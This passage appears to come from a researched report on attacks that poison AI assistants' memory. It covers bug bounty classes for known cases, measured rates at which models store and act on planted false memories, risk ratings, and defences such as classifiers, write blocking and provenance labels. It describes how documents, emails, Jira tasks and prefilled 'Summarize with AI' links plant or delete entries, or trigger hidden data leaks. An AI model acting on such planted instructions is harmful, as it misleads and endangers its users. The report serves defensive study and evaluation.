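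The cloud rules also cover unauthorised changes to user data by someone in the same Google Cloud organisation or project. The third product tier pays $10,000 for these, and an exceptional report earns one and a half times that amount, again $15,000. But Behi's two accounts shared a Jira workspace, which isn't a Google Cloud project, and the rules reduce the reward when an attack requires the victim to do something.

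It is unclear whether the cloud program covers Gemini Enterprise. The program excludes Workspace products, but Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* include a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. This suggests a connection to Google's cloud business, though the shared name doesn't prove that the cloud program covers the assistant. The model was integral to the flaw, so the AI VRP would be the natural place for the report. Under the cloud rules, however, Google passes a report to another program's panel if that would pay more.

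The simplest explanation for the $15,000 is still a rogue action in a standard product, because it gives that exact amount with only one assumption, about the tier. The public record doesn't confirm this, so the $15,000 is not reliable evidence of what context manipulation pays. If the explanation is right, deleting a note about someone's nut allergy might pay more than the $5,000 maximum for context manipulation, at least when the attack also deletes the rest of the memory. A researcher who can both add and delete entries therefore has reason to demonstrate the deletion.

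### The five reports under the current definition

The table separates Google's known decisions from an interpretation of each report under the current rules. It leaves out repeatability because none of the researchers says how many attempts at the finished attack succeeded. All five attacks look repeatable, but a panel would want those numbers.

| Report | Older than the class? | Google's known decision | Interpretation: fit with the definition | Interpretation: likely class now |
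|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embrace The Red: document adds false memories | Yes, reported December 2024 | Abuse risk, low likelihood and low impact; no known reward | Persistent, with fairly little action by the victim; only partly hidden, because Gemini announced the save | Context manipulation, with the notice as the main objection |
| Tenable: web page adds searches that leak saved information | Yes, reported April 2025 | Abuse risk; bounty of unknown size | Changes the search history, not the memory; hidden from most users; the victim visits a page, talks to Gemini and follows a link | Sensitive data exfiltration |
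| SafeBreach: notification adds a false name | Yes when reported in August 2025; fix confirmed after launch | High-priority fix; class and reward unknown | Persistent; hidden from someone who only listens; the victim asks for notifications and says yes | Context manipulation for the false name; rogue action for the control of home devices |
| Behi: email alters memory | Probably not; report date unknown | $1,337; program and class unknown | Persistent if the altered entry stayed in memory; too little detail to judge the other conditions | Context manipulation |
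| Behi: Jira task deletes all memories | Probably not; published March 2026 | $15,000; program and class unknown | Persistent; the deletion was hidden, though the task text was readable in Jira; the victim only asks for a summary | Rogue action, or context manipulation if the panel sees no clear security impact |

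## Estimating the harm and checking a fix

Once a report qualifies, Google still has to decide how serious the attack is. That depends on what the assistant later does with its altered memory, and showing this requires separate evidence.

### From a stored entry to a changed answer

Pulipaka and colleagues measured separately how often assistants store a false entry, retrieve it and act on it. They made 700 pairs, each with an ordinary document, such as a news article or a legal filing, and a false memory to plant. In 500 pairs the memory concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details. In the other 200 it was meant to make an assistant do something harmful, such as leak data. One language model wrote a reusable hidden passage to carry these memories, and another criticised its failures until the passage worked across many documents.

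In tests of six models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 stored the false preference, belief or detail in 99.8% of cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 88.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2% when each model controlled its own memory tool. The rates fell to 75.0%, 54.2% and 13.6% when a separate program chose what to remember. That program saw only the user's request and the assistant's reply, so the false information had to appear in the reply before it could be stored.

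To test the later stages, the researchers opened new conversations without the document, half of them on a subject related to the false memory. A small model that selected relevant entries retrieved the false preference or belief at least 90% of the time in related conversations, and 3–8% of the time in unrelated ones. The paper's headline range of 60–89% is the rate of harmful actions in related tasks after the assistant has retrieved the entry, so it isn't a success rate for the whole attack.

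An appendix follows the same false memories through all three stages for five of the models, which makes it possible to multiply the rates. These are the results for preferences, beliefs and personal details:

| Model | Stores the entry | Retrieves it (related subject) | Acts on it | Whole attack, related subject | Whole attack, unrelated subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 0% |
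| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 0% |

The models rank differently at the first stage of the attack than at the last. GPT-5.5 stored every false entry in this sample, but the whole attack succeeded more often against Gemini, which stored fewer entries but acted on more of them. Claude stored far fewer than GPT-5.4 but gave more altered answers. A report that shows only a high storage rate could therefore overstate the danger of one product compared with another.

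For GPT-5.5, the estimate for one related conversation is

1.00 × 0.95 × 0.611 ≈ 0.58.

Suppose that Anna's assistant behaves like GPT-5.5 in this test, and that two of her next 100 conversations are about drinks. The expected number of answers that favour Brand X is then 2 × 0.58, or about 1.2. If the two conversations are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong is

1 − (1 − 0.58)² ≈ 0.82.

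The estimate assumes that she asks about the party guide, that she doesn't find and delete the entry, and that her questions resemble the related ones in the test. It also treats the rate for unrelated conversations as zero, although 100 trials without a success are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The estimate still shows why persistence matters, because the same entry could affect each new conversation about drinks.

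The Gemini figures warrant more caution. The researchers found no memory tool in publicly circulated copies of Gemini's instructions, so they gave the model a simple substitute. The 73.9% figure applies to the model with that tool, without any checks Google has built around memory in the Gemini app. The researchers confirmed some successful attacks on the live versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, but not on Gemini.

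Deletion needs a different calculation, which the study doesn't cover. If an attacker removes the note about a nut allergy, there is nothing left to retrieve. The harm occurs when Anna asks for a recipe and the assistant would have used the deleted note.

### How low the rating should be

The near-zero rates for unrelated subjects are a good argument for a low rating. A false preference for Brand X has no effect when Anna asks about trains, and she can delete it whenever she finds it. Google rated Rehberger's attack low for both likelihood and impact.

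Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, also arrived at a low rating, using a method adapted from a cybersecurity standard for cars. A threat's impact is the worst of its scores for safety, privacy, money and daily operations. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. Their attacks need only a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's preparation (3) and a common request from the victim (2). The average is

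(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5,

which counts as "very likely". The low rating therefore comes entirely from the impact. For disinformation planted in Gemini's memory, they rated the safety impact minor and the impact on privacy, money and operations negligible.

Their risk rating is inconsistent. In their matrix, a minor impact and a very likely attack should give a medium risk, but their summary table lists the impact as negligible, which produces the published rating of low.

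A more important limitation is that Nassi and colleagues considered how false information might affect the user's mood, but not what the user might do because of it. Their scale covers such consequences. Spending a few dollars on the wrong drinks would be a minor financial loss. The deleted allergy note could plausibly lead to a life-threatening outcome, which the scale rates as critical for safety. On their matrix, a critical impact makes even an unlikely attack a medium risk.

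The rating should therefore reflect the worst entry the attack can reliably plant or delete, which may not be the one in the demonstration. Pulipaka and colleagues found that models often treated invented health conditions, religious practices and money problems as real constraints on their answers. But an attack that plants one kind of entry won't necessarily plant another. Claude stored 64.2% of the false preferences, beliefs and details but only 6.5% of the memories meant to cause harmful actions. A researcher who claims a serious consequence should test the entry that would cause it on an account they control.

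In February 2026 Microsoft published evidence that businesses were already trying to attack AI assistants' memory, which counts against another argument for a low rating, that few people would bother. Over 60 days its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant recommendations. The links typically sat behind a "Summarize with AI" button. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a prompt already filled in that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

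All the companies were real businesses, including some in health and finance and one that sold security products. Ready-made tools make it easy for a website owner to add such a button, and one button can reach every visitor to the site. This weakens the objection that memory attacks don't scale.

However, Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many succeeded. It notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own Copilot. It lists link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, but not Gemini. The findings justify a higher estimate of how often people will try this, but estimating the chance of success against Gemini still requires tests on Gemini.

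### What each defence stops

Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, tested several memory defences on a simulated email assistant. They sent the assistant one malicious email, which planted an instruction in its memory. The instruction stayed dormant until the user mentioned a sensitive subject such as tax or health, and then made the assistant email the user's message to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to keep improving the email against each defence. They also tested the assistant on seven kinds of ordinary task to measure how much the defences impaired its work.

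The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The list of saved entries is the closest match to Gemini's saved info. The searchable archive stores pieces of past conversations.

| Defence | Saved list: attack success | Saved list: average task success | Archive: attack success | Archive: average task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 74% | 85% | 99% |
| No memory writes after reading untrusted content | 0% | 54% | 5% | 71% |
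| Storing only the user's messages | Not applicable | Not applicable | 5% | 89% |
| Limiting entries to 80 characters | 85% | 59% | 30% | 89% |
| Trust labels that block sending | 0% | 51% | 0% | 71% |

The attack steals data, so its success rates don't directly apply to attacks that plant false facts. For example, the length limit would do even less against context manipulation, because a preference for Brand X fits easily into 80 characters.

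**Content classifiers** run before the model answers. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes machine-learning models that scan emails and files for malicious instructions and filter them out. If a classifier catches the passage in the party guide, Anna's assistant never acts on it. But a false alarm can remove harmless material from a summary or block the answer.

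Classifiers fail when an attacker finds wording they don't recognise. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that adapting attacks to Gemini 2.0's defences raised their success rate in 16 of 24 test cases. Google keeps retraining its classifiers in response. Gavish (2026) explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that Google generates variations of each new attack, trains the classifiers on some and tests them on others. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates. A classifier trained to find instructions might also miss a document that only states a false fact about Anna, and a memory program could still pick up that fact.

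Google also surrounds outside content with reminders to ignore any instructions in it. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a short warning cut Gemini's storage rate from 88.6% to zero, even against an attack designed with knowledge of the warning. It only reduced GPT-5.5's rate from 99.8% to 94.6%. A longer, automatically optimised warning brought Kimi's rate down to 6.2%, but a redesigned attack raised it to 64.6%. A reminder that works for one model may therefore fail when Google replaces the model.

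**Blocking memory writes** means that once the assistant has read an email or a shared file, it saves nothing for the rest of the session. This doesn't depend on recognising the attack. Nassi and colleagues recommend a similar rule for Gemini's saved info. In the benchmark, blocking writes stopped every attack on the saved list, but average task success fell from 74% to 54%. After reading the inbox, the assistant could not save anything else from that session, even if the user wanted to keep it.

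The rule must also cover changes and deletions, or an attack like Behi's would still work. It also needs a complete list of untrusted sources. The kind of link Microsoft found would probably get past it, because the text arrives in the user's own input box and looks like something the user typed. Storing only the user's messages has the same weakness but keeps the assistant more useful. It mainly loses the assistant's own suggestions, such as a plan the user wants to return to later.

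User confirmation can catch those links if the confirmation box shows the exact entry and the user reads it. Google says Gemini may ask for approval before risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event. A list of saved entries changes less often than a calendar, so users might tolerate being asked each time. A memory that updates itself constantly would produce so many requests that people would probably approve them without reading.

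SafeBreach's attack showed a worse failure, in which the user said yes to a question they hadn't understood. A confirmation is safer if the app displays it in a separate box with its own button, so that neither the model's wording nor an ordinary "yes" in the chat can count as approval. Even then, a user may approve a plausible false entry. For example, Anna might approve a note about Brand X if she had just read about it in the guide.

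**Visible notices** let the user repair the damage but don't prevent it. A message that the assistant has saved an entry is easy to add and gives Anna a chance to delete the entry. The message fails if she ignores it or is listening instead of looking at the screen. If an entry is deleted, she also needs a way to restore it.

According to Google, Gemini shows users a security warning when it has blocked a risk or excluded suspicious content. These warnings appear only when a defence detects something. If the classifier misses the passage in the party guide, Anna gets an ordinary summary with no warning, so she can conclude very little from the absence of one.

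**Recording where a memory came from** lets the assistant treat it differently later. In the strictest defence that Das and colleagues tested, any entry written after the assistant reads untrusted content gets a permanent label. A session that retrieves a labelled entry, or reads untrusted content itself, can't send anything out. A planted instruction can affect the assistant only if it is retrieved, and retrieving it blocks sending. The researchers proved that the attack can't succeed as long as the labels are complete, and it never succeeded in their tests.

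The drawback was that the assistant could no longer read an email and reply to it in the same session unless the user stepped in. The guarantee also fails if tainted information loses its label, for example when the assistant copies it into an entry marked as trusted.

This rule would not have helped Anna, because writing a drinks list full of Brand X sends nothing to anyone. To protect against false facts, the assistant has to use the record when it answers. It could ignore entries that came from other people's documents, or tell Anna that her supposed preference came from a party guide. Google could also use the record to find every entry that a particular file had planted, which makes the record the most useful of these defences for cleaning up after an attack.

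### What a retest must show

After a fix, the original attack should no longer write anything to memory. One failed attempt proves little. If the attack used to work in three attempts out of ten, the chance that ten new attempts would all fail without any fix is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03.

Ten clean attempts are therefore reasonable evidence of a fix in that case. If the attack used to work one time in ten, it takes 29 clean attempts to bring the chance of seeing no successes without a fix below 5%. This is another reason to record the success rate in the original report.

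The tester also has to vary the attack. Gavish describes quick fixes that block known text patterns, which a reworded passage might avoid. When Google fixed the flaws Nassi and colleagues reported, it reran their attacks along with numerous variations. Google also runs its tests with and without a new defence to measure its effect. Outside researchers can't switch a defence off, so they have to compare their results with those from before the fix. They should inspect the saved entries directly instead of asking the assistant what it remembers, and check again later in case a separate program updates the memory after the conversation.

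Blocking new writes does not remove false entries already in the store. To test the cleanup, a tester can plant an entry before the fix and start a new conversation on a related subject afterwards. The entry should be gone, or at least no longer affect answers. An unrelated subject is a poor test because the attack almost never showed up in such conversations even without a fix. If the entry is gone but Brand X still appears, the assistant may be drawing on an old chat that contains the same claim. If the attack deletes memories, the cleanup should restore them.

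Ordinary memory also has to keep working, since switching the feature off would pass every other test. Pulipaka and colleagues checked their optimised warning against 60 direct requests to save something, and both models they tested complied with all of them. A retest should report each kind of task separately, because an average can hide a complete failure. When Das and colleagues blocked writes, the average was moderate even though the assistant failed every task that relied on memories from an email session. The hardest case for Anna is when she has just opened a stranger's party guide and then types that she is allergic to nuts. The assistant should save the allergy and nothing from the guide.
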